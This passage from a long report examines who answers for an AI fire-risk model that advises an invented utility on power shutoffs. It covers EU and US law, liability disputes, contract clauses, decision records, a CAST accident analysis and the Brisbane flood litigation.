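| Nothing she can see is independent of the model | The people who can check its inputs, such as the head of mapping for trees |
| Most managers miss the same planted error | The developers, who build an automatic check, with the head of mapping withholding the score until it works |
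| One manager misses errors that her colleagues catch | A colleague, on evenings of high fire danger, until she has had more training |
| Managers refuse good recommendations about as often as bad ones | The executive, who limits refusals to stated grounds, such as a crew report that contradicts the score |
| Refusals bring complaints or penalties | The safety director, who reviews refusals in place of the manager's own superiors |

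If drills showed that managers made the software's decisions worse even with good information and enough time, it might be better to let the software cut the power automatically within tested limits. Douer and Meyer warn that keeping a person who adds nothing in the loop may only satisfy a regulation, and may expose her to legal liability and self-blame for outcomes she hardly influenced. The law may still require human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, but the executive and the developers could provide some of it by setting limits and monitoring results.

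That case looks unlikely for the invented utility at present. Its model cannot detect new trees, and nobody has validated it well enough to let it act alone. The duty manager also has information that the software lacks, such as which households have not confirmed receiving their batteries, so she should still decide whether to order a shutoff.

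## Fixing the allocation in law, regulation and contract

The invented utility can give its head of mapping the power to withhold a score and test its duty managers before the fire season. But it cannot bind the map supplier or the developer without a contract, and it cannot decide alone who compensates people whose houses burn. Legislators and courts have already settled some of these questions, with different results in Europe and the United States, so this section considers the same utility in each place.

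### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of its Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It is hard for the utility to determine whether a model that only advises is a "safety component".

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, which places the system on the market, determines the intended purpose. Systems that serve only efficiency or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Under this definition, the fire-risk model looks like a safety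 component, since its purpose is to prevent fires and its wrong score left a dangerous line live.

The European Commission had taken a narrower view in draft guidelines two months earlier. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that to count as high-risk under the draft, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes supportive or informational systems. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments confer under a separate directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a designated utility but not at an undesignated one. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

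The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies electricity-sector software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdown procedures. Software that warns a control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. The shutoff model resembles both. The Commission also reasons, correctly, that a false warning would not cause an outage, but it ignores missed warnings, and the invented fire began with one. The new definition has a separate test for failures, which gives a court good reason to consider missed warnings.

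| Model and use | High-risk under point 2? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-risk score sold to a designated utility for shutoff decisions | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent fires, though a provider could argue that it only advises |
| The same score sold for planning tree-cutting | Probably not | The Commission excludes predictive maintenance where other safeguards remain |
| Water-level model linked to lock management for road traffic | Yes, on the draft examples | The Commission lists it |
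| Flood forecast that a designated water company uses to time releases from a drinking-water reservoir | Probably | A wrong forecast could endanger people downstream |
| Flood forecast that a town uses to plan evacuations | No | Flood warning is not one of the services in point 2 |

A utility that buys the tree-cutting version and uses it for shutoffs could take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 imposes them on any organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The amended article obliges the original provider to help by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified, for example in a manual, that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. In that case, the utility could have all the provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

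### What providers and deployers must do

Under the Act, the organisation that uses a system is the deployer. If the utility buys its model, the developer is the provider and the utility is the deployer. If the utility builds the model for its own use, as PG&E does with much of its system, it is both. The next table lists the duties that matter most for the shutoff, and the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties.

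| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output (Article 14) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
| Input data | Specify what data the system needs | Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative for the purpose |
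| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems | Correct or withdraw a faulty system, and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |

The rule on input data fits the case of the old map well. If the utility buys the map and feeds it to the model, the utility must make sure the map is still relevant. If the developer bundles the map with the model, the duty stays mainly with the developer. The rule on oversight fits the duty manager's case less well. It covers competence and authority, two of the four things a duty holder needs, but not time. A regulator could perhaps treat a duty manager who has ten minutes too little to decide as lacking "support", but the utility would be unwise to rely on the law to reveal that problem.

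The Act also requires a provider to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for its high-risk system, specifying the information and technical access the supplier will give. The 2026 amendment makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The list of supplies doesn't mention data, so a map supplier could dispute whether the requirement applies. If the utility is only a deployer and buys the map directly, the Act doesn't require an agreement between the utility and the supplier.

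These duties are not urgent for a utility with an existing model. They apply to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on the relevant date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs its model before December 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. It is not yet settled whether retraining the model every season counts as a significant design change.

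People affected by infrastructure decisions also get fewer rights than people affected by most other high-risk systems. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but it excludes critical infrastructure systems, which are listed in point 2 of Annex III (European Commission, *Article 27*). Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, with the same exclusion (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*).

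The exemption makes some sense for a pressure sensor, which makes no decisions about individuals, but less for a shutoff that cuts power to a person on a breathing machine. Neither the 120 medical customers nor the 40 households that lost their homes could use Article 86 to ask what part the model played. A national regulator could still require the utility to tell them, and the utility could promise in its terms of service to do so.

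### Is a map a product?

European households could also sue the developer. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence if the claimant shows a defect, damage and a causal link between them. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. An EU developer therefore can't argue that software supplied without hardware isn't a product, the argument that makes English claims so difficult.

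A breach of the AI Act can help a claimant prove that a product was defective. If the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume the defect, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. The classification of the fire model therefore affects what victims have to prove as well as what fines the developer risks.

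The directive's recitals exclude information, and the content of digital files such as e-books, from the definition of a product. A one-off file of tree heights looks like information. But a digital service that a product needs in order to work counts as part of the product, and one of the recitals' examples is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A live feed of tree heights into the risk model seems very similar. The same measurements could therefore count as information or as part of a product depending on how the supplier delivers them, which is odd, since a household's loss is the same either way. Courts will also have to decide whether a wrong risk score is a defect in the software or just wrong information that the software produced.

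A US federal appeals court faced this question about an aviation chart in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981). The case arose from a 1964 crash that killed all 29 people aboard an airliner approaching Las Vegas. The pilots were using a chart from Jeppesen, which turns government flight data into charts. The data were correct, but the chart's overhead and side views appeared to use the same scale, when one covered 15 miles and the other three. The court treated the chart as a defective product. By that reasoning, a risk screen could be defective because of how it presents accurate data, for example if it shows a score based on an old survey without the survey's date.

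In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court went further and held that Jeppesen could be strictly liable even though it had faithfully reproduced a landing procedure that the government had designed badly. The case arose from a 1973 cargo plane crash in Alaska that killed the six crew members. The court held Jeppesen could be liable because the chart was its product, and noted that the company could detect errors and had a way to seek corrections. A developer that packages somebody else's vegetation map into a fire model is in much the same position.

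In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) the same court refused to apply the rule to a mushroom guide whose readers had become seriously ill. It treated a book as a set of ideas, and compared a chart to a compass because both are technical tools that people use directly. A map layer that feeds a shutoff model is much closer to the compass. But these judgments interpret state law and don't bind state courts, and no court seems to have applied them to a machine-learned risk map, so neither an American developer that defends itself as a publisher nor a household that sues it could be confident of winning.

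### American rules on who decides

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. The closest it has to an official division of responsibility is a framework for AI in critical infrastructure that the Department of Homeland Security published in November 2024. The framework recommends duties for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and the public sector. For example, owners and operators should keep people involved in consequential decisions and tell the public how they use AI. The framework has no separate category for data suppliers, so the company that sold the old map would have to look for its duties among those listed for developers.

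The framework was always voluntary. An advisory board of executives, academics and officials helped write it under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department ended the board members' terms the same month. A utility can still use the framework as a checklist, but it would be hard to argue that it sets a standard of care.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber agency and several partners published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is more specific than the framework, advising operators to require vendors to disclose AI built into their products, keep the ability to switch it off, and leave people responsible for functional safety. It also advises against using large language models for safety decisions. This guidance is voluntary too, though an insurer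 or a court could well ask why a utility ignored it.

Binding federal reliability standards for the high-voltage grid require a transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, which can include ordering customers' supply cut. Companies that receive its instructions must obey unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada shows why operators must be able to use this authority in practice. The official investigation found that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout. Nobody did so, and the investigators recommended protecting operators who cut demand under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation.

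These standards do not cover local distribution lines, so they would not apply to the hypothetical circuit. In California, the authority to shut it off comes from state law and the state regulator. The federal rules are still a good model for the duty manager's role, because they both grant authority over the switch and require others to obey. The duty manager would also need the recommended protection from retaliation.

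### Paying for the fire and for the shutoff

A California utility can be held liable for a fire it failed to prevent and fined for running a power shutoff badly. Liability for fires rests mainly on inverse condemnation, a doctrine based on the state constitution's rule that government must compensate owners when it takes or damages property for public use. Courts extended it to private utilities. Mondaq's *Looking Ahead At California’s Shifting Wildfire Liability Landscape* (2026) explains that a utility whose equipment starts a fire owes compensation for damaged property even if it was careful. The theory is that everyone who benefits from the lines should share the cost through their bills.

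But the utility can pass the cost on to customers only if the regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides that it managed its system prudently enough. In 2017 the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $379 million for fires in 2007. A 2019 law made recovery easier for utilities that hold a safety certificate and created a fund to pay claims. For the invented utility, the old map would matter most in the regulator's review. The households could win compensation for their houses without relying on it, but the regulator would want to know why nobody had replaced it.

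Different rules apply to shutoffs. The regulator requires utilities to use them only as a last resort, warn customers and report afterwards. Customers who lose money can rarely sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a class action over PG&E's 2019 shutoffs could not proceed because it would interfere with the regulator's authority. The table lists some outcomes.

| Event | What went wrong | Consequence for the company |
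|---|---|---|
| Camp Fire, California, 2018 | A worn hook failed on an old PG&E transmission line, and 85 people died | Guilty plea to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, with a fine of about $3.5 million |
| Fires involving PG&E, 2015–2018 | Several fires, including the Camp Fire | $25.5 billion in settlements with victims, insurers and local governments |
| PG&E's shutoffs, autumn 2019 | The website crashed, and about 50,000 customers got no advance notice | $106 million penalty, with $86 million in earlier bill credits counted towards it |
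| Oregon fires, 2020 | PacifiCorp left lines live in a windstorm despite warnings | A jury found gross negligence and recklessness in 2023, and the company appealed |
| Maui fires, 2023 | Hawaiian Electric had no shutoff programme | About $2 billion as its share of a $4 billion settlement |

Before the Camp Fire, PG&E warned about 70,000 customers of a possible shutoff, then cancelled it because the weather did not meet the company's criteria. Its shutoff policy at the time did not cover the high-voltage line that started the fire, so that line would have stayed live even if PG&E had gone ahead.

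The 2019 penalty was large for a failure of communication but tiny compared with the fire settlements. But in 2021 the regulator found that the state's big utilities had not properly weighed the harm their shutoffs did, and barred them from recovering lost sales revenue from customers until they improved.

### The 2026 dispute over liability

California's politicians spent much of 2026 arguing over who should pay for utility fires, after two state bodies had reported that the present system was unsustainable. The California Earthquake Authority, the state's earthquake insurer, recommended replacing strict liability with a negligence standard, which would need a constitutional amendment. Both reports also discussed ending subrogation, the right of an insurer that has paid a policyholder to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Mondaq cites the Authority's estimate that ending subrogation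 alone would cut utilities' settlement payments by 35 to 40 percent.

Governor Gavin Newsom took up the idea of limiting insurers' claims, then dropped it after opposition from fire survivors, insurers and consumer groups. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal that leaves out most of Newsom’s big demands* (2026) describes the compromise, Senate Bill 492, which included a "fast-pay" programme with 60 days to decide whether a claim was valid and 30 more to make an offer. According to CBS News' *California lawmakers set to vote on scaled-back wildfire liability deal after Newsom*, the bill would also have restricted the sale of claims to investors, barred some executive bonuses after destructive fires and let insurers keep their right to sue. The bill failed on 1 September when the Assembly declined to vote on it.

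The chief executives of PG&E and Edison argued to legislators that investors facing these risks demand a higher return or go elsewhere (*California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Customers eventually pay that return. After the bill failed, the rating agency Fitch downgraded its outlook for PG&E. In October Poppe said that inaction would "continue to get increasingly expensive for our customers" (DiGangi, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*, 2026).

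Survivors' and consumer groups answered that the companies should stop starting fires, and they had some strong figures to support them. Edison's profit rose from $1.3 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025, although investigators found that its equipment had sparked the Eaton fire, which killed 19 people in January 2025. The regulator stressed in its report that utility equipment causes only about 6 percent of the state's ignitions each year. But the three big utilities caused at least seven of the state's 20 most destructive fires, and the dispute is about those fires.

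Ratepayers have interests on both sides. They and utility shareholders each fund half of the state's $18 billion wildfire fund, so ratepayers benefit if utilities pay out less. Many are also policyholders, and insurers warned that Newsom's proposal could raise premiums by up to 50 percent. *Wildfire bill flameout sad for California* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, also raises the possibility that insurers would stop selling policies even in leafy city neighbourhoods. Ending subrogation would move part of the cost of fires from electricity bills and shareholders to insurance premiums without reducing the total, and homeowners in dangerous places would probably pay more of it.

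Neither side gave much attention to how the rules affect the shutoff decision. The next table shows the invented utility's break-even probability, recalculated from the earlier illustrative losses but counting only the costs the company would pay.

| Liability rule | Company pays for a fire | Company pays for a shutoff | Company's break-even | With a score of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for everything | $2 billion | $4 million | 0.2% | Cut |
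| Customers bear most shutoff losses | $2 billion | $0.5 million | 0.025% | Cut |
| Insurers cannot recover, so it pays 40% less for fires | $1.2 billion | $4 million | 0.33% | Leave on |
| Both changes | $1.2 billion | $0.5 million | 0.04% | Cut |

California is probably nearest to the second row, where the company has a reason to cut power too often. Ending subrogation would move it towards the last row, where the threshold is still far below the 0.2 percent reached by counting everyone's losses. The resulting drop in shutoffs might therefore not cause many more fires, though the reform would weaken the company's reason to replace bad equipment. The better safeguard is a rule requiring the executive to set the threshold using everyone's losses, whoever pays for them. PG&E's ratio is an attempt to do this.

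A change to negligence would affect the model more directly. The 40 households would have to prove that the utility fell below a reasonable standard of care. To do so, they would need to find out how old the map was, who knew, and what other utilities do about their maps. The utility, the developer and the supplier hold those records. A state that moves to negligence without giving victims access to them would make opaque software an advantage for defendants in court. Dickie (2026) reports in *Wildfire Lawsuits Against Utilities Fuel a Debate Over Who Should Pay* that other Western states are also considering protections for utilities.

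### How contracts move the burden

Contracts decide how the companies in the chain divide the cost of compensation after somebody has paid the victims. The usual starting terms favour the suppliers. A data supplier may license its map "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or fit for any purpose. A software developer may limit its liability to the fees from the past year and require the customer to check every output before relying on it. That checking falls to the duty manager, who has not been given time to do it, so the contract makes her the liability sink.

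Suppose the developer charges $400,000 a year and the fire causes $60 million of damage. With liability capped at one year's fees, the developer would pay less than 1 percent of the loss, even if its own mistake caused the fire. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, could make it liable for the whole amount. But a small software company would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so an unlimited indemnity is often worth no more than the company's insurance.

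The utility should also read the developer's insurance policy, because a certificate shows only that the policy exists. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The fire model is not generative, but a summary tool that gives the wrong location for a fallen branch could be, and some insurers have drafted exclusions covering all AI.

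Legislation limits how far contracts can exclude liability. The EU's product liability directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to injured people by contract, although businesses can still divide the cost among themselves. Under the EU's Data Act, a company cannot exclude liability for gross negligence relating to data through terms it imposes on another business. American law generally gives commercial parties more freedom, but a disclaimer between a utility and its supplier does not bind a household that never signed it.

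Audit rights cost less than indemnities and may do more good. A utility that can inspect the developer's test results by region could discover before fire season that nobody had tested the model in eucalyptus. Audit rights can also require the developer to preserve records after a fire and show them to the regulator, so that it could not withhold them as commercially confidential.

### Clauses for the invented utility

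The following terms are meant to make each party financially responsible for what it controls. They are written for a utility that buys its model from the developer and its map from a separate supplier. The figures are illustrative.

| Clause | Who controls the risk | What the contract requires | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | Map supplier | A machine-readable date on every part of the map, and notice when a survey becomes a year old | Supplier: a $10,000 credit for each week of late notice, and up to $5 million if a wrong date contributes to a fire |
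| Map replacement | Utility | A new survey each year, or no score for that circuit | Utility |
| Tested conditions | Developer | A list of conditions that the utility can check before relying on a score | Developer, up to $20 million, for errors it should have found within those conditions |
| Old-data block | Developer | Software that refuses to score a circuit if its tree data are over a year old | Developer, up to $20 million, if the block fails |
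| Model updates | Developer | 30 days' notice, results on past seasons, and the right to keep the old version meanwhile | Developer |
| Threshold | Utility | No change to the cut-off or the assumed losses without the executive's written approval | Utility |
| Audit | Developer and supplier | Access for the safety director and the regulator, and preservation of records after a fire | Utility, unless the audit finds a breach |
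| Staff | Utility | No term that makes individual staff responsible for verifying outputs, and legal defence for staff who act in good faith | Utility |
| Victims | Utility | The utility pays households first and recovers from the others afterwards | Utility, then whoever breached a clause |
| Insurance | Each company | Cover at least equal to its cap, with no exclusion for the AI it supplies | Each company |

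The clause on tested conditions is a contractual version of the drilling presumption. The weekly credits are small, but they may change the supplier's behaviour more than the $5 million, because every late notice costs the supplier money, while fires are rare and it can hope never to cause one.

If the fire with the two-year-old map causes $60 million of damage, the result depends on which safeguard failed.

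| What happened | Supplier pays | Developer pays | Utility pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier put the wrong survey date in the file | $5 million | Nothing | $55 million |
| The date was right, but the developer's block failed | Nothing | $20 million | $40 million |
| The block worked, and a utility manager overrode it | Nothing | Nothing | $60 million |

The utility pays most of the loss in every row, partly because it can afford to and partly because it had more control. It owns the line, set the threshold, chose to rely on the model, and could have sent a crew to look at the trees. A supplier that earns a few hundred thousand dollars a year from the map would refuse unlimited liability, or charge so much for it that the utility would buy fewer maps. A court might divide the fault differently (after the 2011 Brisbane flood, one initially divided it by percentages), and the caps would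 then limit only what the companies owed one another.

The promise to pay victims first also depends on the utility's finances. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and about half of the $13.5 billion it owed individual fire victims came as its own shares, whose value moved with the market. A small utility liable for a $2 billion fire could leave households worse off than PG&E's victims. Its regulator would have to require enough insurance, or membership of a shared fund, before the fire season, because the utility's contracts with its suppliers cannot make up the shortfall.

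## Recording, investigating and answering for harm

Contracts can settle who pays if a survey date was wrong, but years later somebody has to prove what the date was and whether the duty manager could see it. The utility can do that only if it saved the evidence at the time, and it has to save it every evening because nobody knows in advance which evening's evidence will be needed.

### What a decision record has to hold

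A record is good enough if a stranger could reconstruct the decision from it without asking anyone who was there. The record for the evening of the invented fire might contain the following, with all values illustrative.

| What to record | Entry for the evening of the fire |
|---|---|
| Input data and their dates | Weather forecast issued at 15:00; tree map from a survey two years earlier |
| Model version | Version 4.2, installed in May |
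| Estimate and uncertainty | 3% × 6% × 50% = 0.09%, with a range of 0.05% to 0.15% |
| Threshold in force | 0.2%, which the executive approved in March |
| What the duty manager saw | A saved image of her screen, with the score and the wind forecast but no survey date |
| Action | Power left on, 17:10 |
| Reason | "Score well below threshold, meteorologist agrees" |

An investigator could load version 4.2, swap in a current tree map and get 0.3 percent, which would prove that the old map was enough to reverse the recommendation. The saved screen would show that the duty manager had no sign of the problem. The uncertainty range would also be useful, although it was wrong. Its upper limit was 0.15 percent, so the developers had evidently not counted the age of the data as a source of error.

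The duty manager should record a reason whether she follows the score or overrides it. If only overrides need one, she has an incentive to follow the score, and the record will contain no reason on evenings like this one. She should also write it before she knows the outcome, since people remember their reasons differently after a disaster. Similarly, *Decisions without deciders*, a Space Review article about automated systems that allocate satellite services in a crisis, warns that an explanation generated afterwards by a second model will be plausible rather than true.

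The article calls for three records: what the system observed and how confident it was, the options it had and the score of each, and the model version in force. The table above leaves out the options, which at the utility might include cutting the whole circuit, cutting only the forested section, or waiting for the next forecast. An investigator would also want to know if the duty manager's screen offered only "on" and "off".

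The utility should test its records before it needs them to investigate a fire. Each month the safety director could pick 20 old decisions at random and ask the developers to reproduce the scores. If they can't, the records are incomplete. The utility also has to keep the records for longer than the EU AI Act's minimum of six months. A sensible minimum is however long the law allows people to sue, because lawsuits can begin years after the harm. Victims of the 2011 Brisbane flood began theirs three years later.

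### Sixty seconds or the whole season

Hnatushenko and colleagues, who proposed the presumption about liability for autonomous drilling, also propose a log that works like an aircraft's flight recorder. In every control cycle, perhaps every 200 milliseconds, the system would record:

- the sensor inputs
- the action it chose and up to three that it rejected
- its confidence in each of these and an estimate of the risk
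- any human override, and how long after the AI's action it came

They expect that storing all this for a drilling operation of several weeks would take petabytes (millions of gigabytes), so the system would hold only the last 60 seconds of data and save it permanently when something unusual happened, such as a pressure spike, an override or a drop in the AI's confidence. Their storage estimate looks high, because four weeks at five cycles a second makes about 12 million records, and one petabyte would allow more than 80 megabytes for each.

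A shutoff decision needs a different log because its errors develop slowly and without obvious signs. On the evening of the fire, the model was confident and the duty manager agreed with it, so a log triggered by overrides or low confidence would not have kept a permanent record. Suppose the branch hit the line at 21:40. A recording of the minute before would help explain the spark, but the duty manager had made the decision four and a half hours earlier, and the old map had been in the model for months.

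The utility can keep everything. If it scores 300 circuits every hour, it produces about 2.6 million records a year. At 10 kilobytes each, they would take up 26 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Maps and weather forecasts are much larger, but the utility needs to store each version only once if every record identifies the version it used.

Hnatushenko and colleagues would also let regulators inspect the log with no exemption for trade secrets, arguing that it reveals only inputs, outputs and scores, not the model's internal weights. The argument is strong in the drilling case, where the inputs come largely from the rig's own sensors, but in the shutoff one of the inputs is the map supplier's product. The supplier could reasonably object to handing over its whole map, but the regulator needs only the tree heights near one circuit and can view them in confidence.

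### Why investigators leave blame to others

Complete records also make it easier to punish people, and staff who expect punishment will write down less. Aviation has faced this problem for longer than most industries. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators collect. The Board may publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript, but not the recording itself.

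One reason for the separation is that people speak more freely to someone who can't punish them. Another is that a court only has to decide whether somebody fell below a standard, while an investigator has to find whatever would prevent the next accident, including things that were nobody's fault.

Keeping safety investigations separate from legal proceedings doesn't make anyone immune from prosecution. Five years after the National Transportation Safety Board reported on the San Bruno pipeline explosion, a federal jury convicted PG&E of violating pipeline safety law and of obstructing the Board's investigation.

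The United States has no equivalent for electricity, because the Board covers pipelines but not power lines. In California, the state fire agency investigates fires that a power line may have started and can refer cases to prosecutors, and the utilities commission can impose penalties. A duty manager would be wise to bring a lawyer to an interview with either agency, which may help her but make it harder to learn what happened.

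Companies usually handle mistakes through a just culture, a policy that protects honest error reports while still punishing recklessness. EU aviation law defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. At the invented utility, the policy would protect an analyst who reports that she typed in the wrong survey date and the duty manager who trusted a low score. It would not protect a manager who switched off the software's block on old data to avoid an expensive shutoff and told nobody, or anyone who deleted records after the fire. It also wouldn't excuse the company from paying compensation or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

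The difficult cases are in between. Suppose the duty manager skipped a required call to the meteorologist because everyone skips it on busy evenings. Many safety managers would apply a substitution test, which asks whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same. If so, punishing her would achieve little, and the utility should find out why people skip the call. Thompson rejected the excuse that anyone would have done the same, because it could clear every person in turn. The substitution test avoids this objection only if the utility, after clearing her, also questions the people who designed the shifts.

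### CAST on the invented fire

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's five-step method for analysing accidents. It is based on STAMP, her theory that accidents result from failures of control. Suppose an independent team uses CAST to investigate the fire, at a utility that had not yet made any of the improvements described so far. All the details are illustrative.

The team first collects facts and withholds judgement. It states the hazard, a live line that could start an uncontainable fire, and then draws up a timeline.

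| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Two years earlier | The supplier surveys the trees |
| Previous autumn and winter | The mapping analyst asks twice for a new survey, and the executive refuses both times |
| Spring | Three reviewers approve the model for this circuit |
| 16:00 | The model scores the circuit at 0.09% |
| 17:10 | The duty manager leaves the power on |
| 21:40 | A eucalyptus branch hits the line, and the circuit breaker opens |
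| Two seconds later | The breaker closes again automatically, and a second burst of sparks lights the grass |
| 22:30 | The first fire crew arrives |

The breaker worked as its designers intended. Automatic reclosing restores power quickly when a branch brushes a line and falls away, and utilities often turn it off in fire weather. The hypothetical utility's procedure was to turn it off only on circuits scoring above 0.1 percent.

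Next, the team draws the control structure twice, once from the company's documents and once from how people worked. In the documents, the mapping team "maintains data quality", but in practice it had no means of doing so and never spoke to the developers.

The longest step is to go through the controllers one at a time and ask why each person's conduct seemed reasonable to them then.

| Controller | Contribution | Why it made sense at the time | What would have helped |
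|---|---|---|---|
| Duty manager | Left the power on | The score was far below the threshold, and its predecessors had been sound for three seasons | The survey date beside the score |
| Mapping analyst | Let the old map stay in use | She had asked for a new one and had no power to withdraw the old one | Authority to withhold a score |
| Developers | Built software that accepted a map of any age | The specification set no limit, and they had tested only with current maps | A test with deliberately old maps |
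| Executive | Refused the new survey | The request was to "refresh vegetation data" and did not mention fire | A request that gave the change in estimated risk |
| Head of the control room | Tied automatic reclosing to the score | Reclosing prevents many short outages, and the model seemed accurate | A warning that other safeguards used the same score |
| Regulator | Never asked about old data | It received reports only after shutoffs | Reports on windy evenings when the power stayed on |

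The team then looks for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication, budget pressure and gradual change. Here it finds that the shutoff, the reclosing rule and the standby crews all depended on one score, so a single old map disabled all three. Different departments had written the three rules in different years, and each had treated the others' rules as a backup.

The last step is to write recommendations, each with an owner, a deadline and a way to check that it works. For example, one might be to turn off reclosing on every forest circuit whenever the meteorologist declares fire weather, whatever the score. The head of the control room would own it, and the safety director would check the switch records after each windy day.

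A report that named the outdated map as the root cause would probably have led the utility to buy a new map and leave the reclosing rule unchanged. The next bad score, whatever its cause, would then have disabled the same three safeguards.

The column of good reasons explains how the accident happened, though it can look like a list of excuses. A disciplinary panel or a court would still have to decide separately whether, for example, the executive should have asked what "refresh" meant.

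### The Brisbane flood

The most informative court case on this kind of decision did not involve AI. In January 2011, engineers in Queensland, Australia, had to use uncertain rain forecasts to decide when to release water from a dam. They worked from a flood manual, which served roughly the same purpose as the utility's threshold and procedure.

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and holds back floods, so the more water it stores, the less room it has for a flood. Four engineers took shifts operating it and the smaller Somerset Dam upstream. Their manual put the dam's safety first, then protecting the city, then keeping low bridges downstream open.

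According to the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the reservoir had risen by the morning of 8 January past the level at which protecting the city became the primary consideration. The engineers still held releases to about 1,300 cubic metres a second until the evening of 9 January, which kept two major bridges open. Extreme rain then raised the inflow to as much as 11,561 cubic metres a second on 11 January, and the engineers had to release enormous volumes to protect the dam.

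The river peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres a second just above the city, where flows over about 4,000 cause urban flooding. Releases from Wivenhoe made up 39 to 51 percent of the peak, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019).

The engineers' choice resembled the duty manager's. Releasing more water early would certainly have closed some bridges, but it might have spared parts of the city from a flood that was not yet certain.

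#### The judgment and the shares

In 2014, the owner of a flooded sporting goods shop sued on behalf of more than 6,500 people and businesses. The owner filed the case in New South Wales because Queensland had no class-action law at the time. The suit was against the engineers' three employers, not the engineers.

In November 2019, the trial judge found all three employers liable for the engineers' negligence. He held that the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts when choosing strategies, that they had relied mostly on rain already on the ground, and that they had given the bridges priority over the city. In its summary, the court called these "systemic failures" rather than mistakes made under pressure. An expert's simulation of competent operation showed that the shop would not have flooded.

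The judge did not divide the liability until May 2020. He assigned each engineer a percentage, mainly by counting shifts, and made each employer liable for its own engineers' percentages.

| Defendant | Its engineers' shares | Total | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seqwater, which owned the dams | 37.5% and 12.5% | 50% | Won its appeal in September 2021 |
| SunWater, its contractor | 30% (the senior engineer) | 30% | Settled before the appeal |
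| State of Queensland | 20% | 20% | Settled before the appeal |

SunWater and the State agreed to pay 440 million Australian dollars between them, the legal news service Lawyerly reports. A judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' law firm. On 12 April 2022 the High Court of Australia refused to hear the claimants' challenge to Seqwater's victory, saying the case was not suitable for considering the law involved.

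Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland bar, reports that the claimants recovered only half of their damages. It also puts the total losses in the billions, and if that is right, 440 million was well under half of that total.

The companies also failed to pass the cost on. Seqwater tried to recover from SunWater under their contract, but the trial judge held that a clause excluding "indirect and consequential loss" prevented it. SunWater sued over insurance cover for the class action and lost to 15 insurers, Insurance News reports.

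#### Why the appeal went the other way

The appeal judges reversed the decision partly because they read the manual differently. The engineers had to predict how high the reservoir would rise, and the trial judge had accepted that they should assume no water would leave the dam in the meantime, over as much as four days. That assumption raises the predicted level and so calls for large early releases. The appeal judges found that the manual did not require it. They held that, without it, the evidence did not show that a competent engineer would necessarily have released more water between 6 and 9 January.

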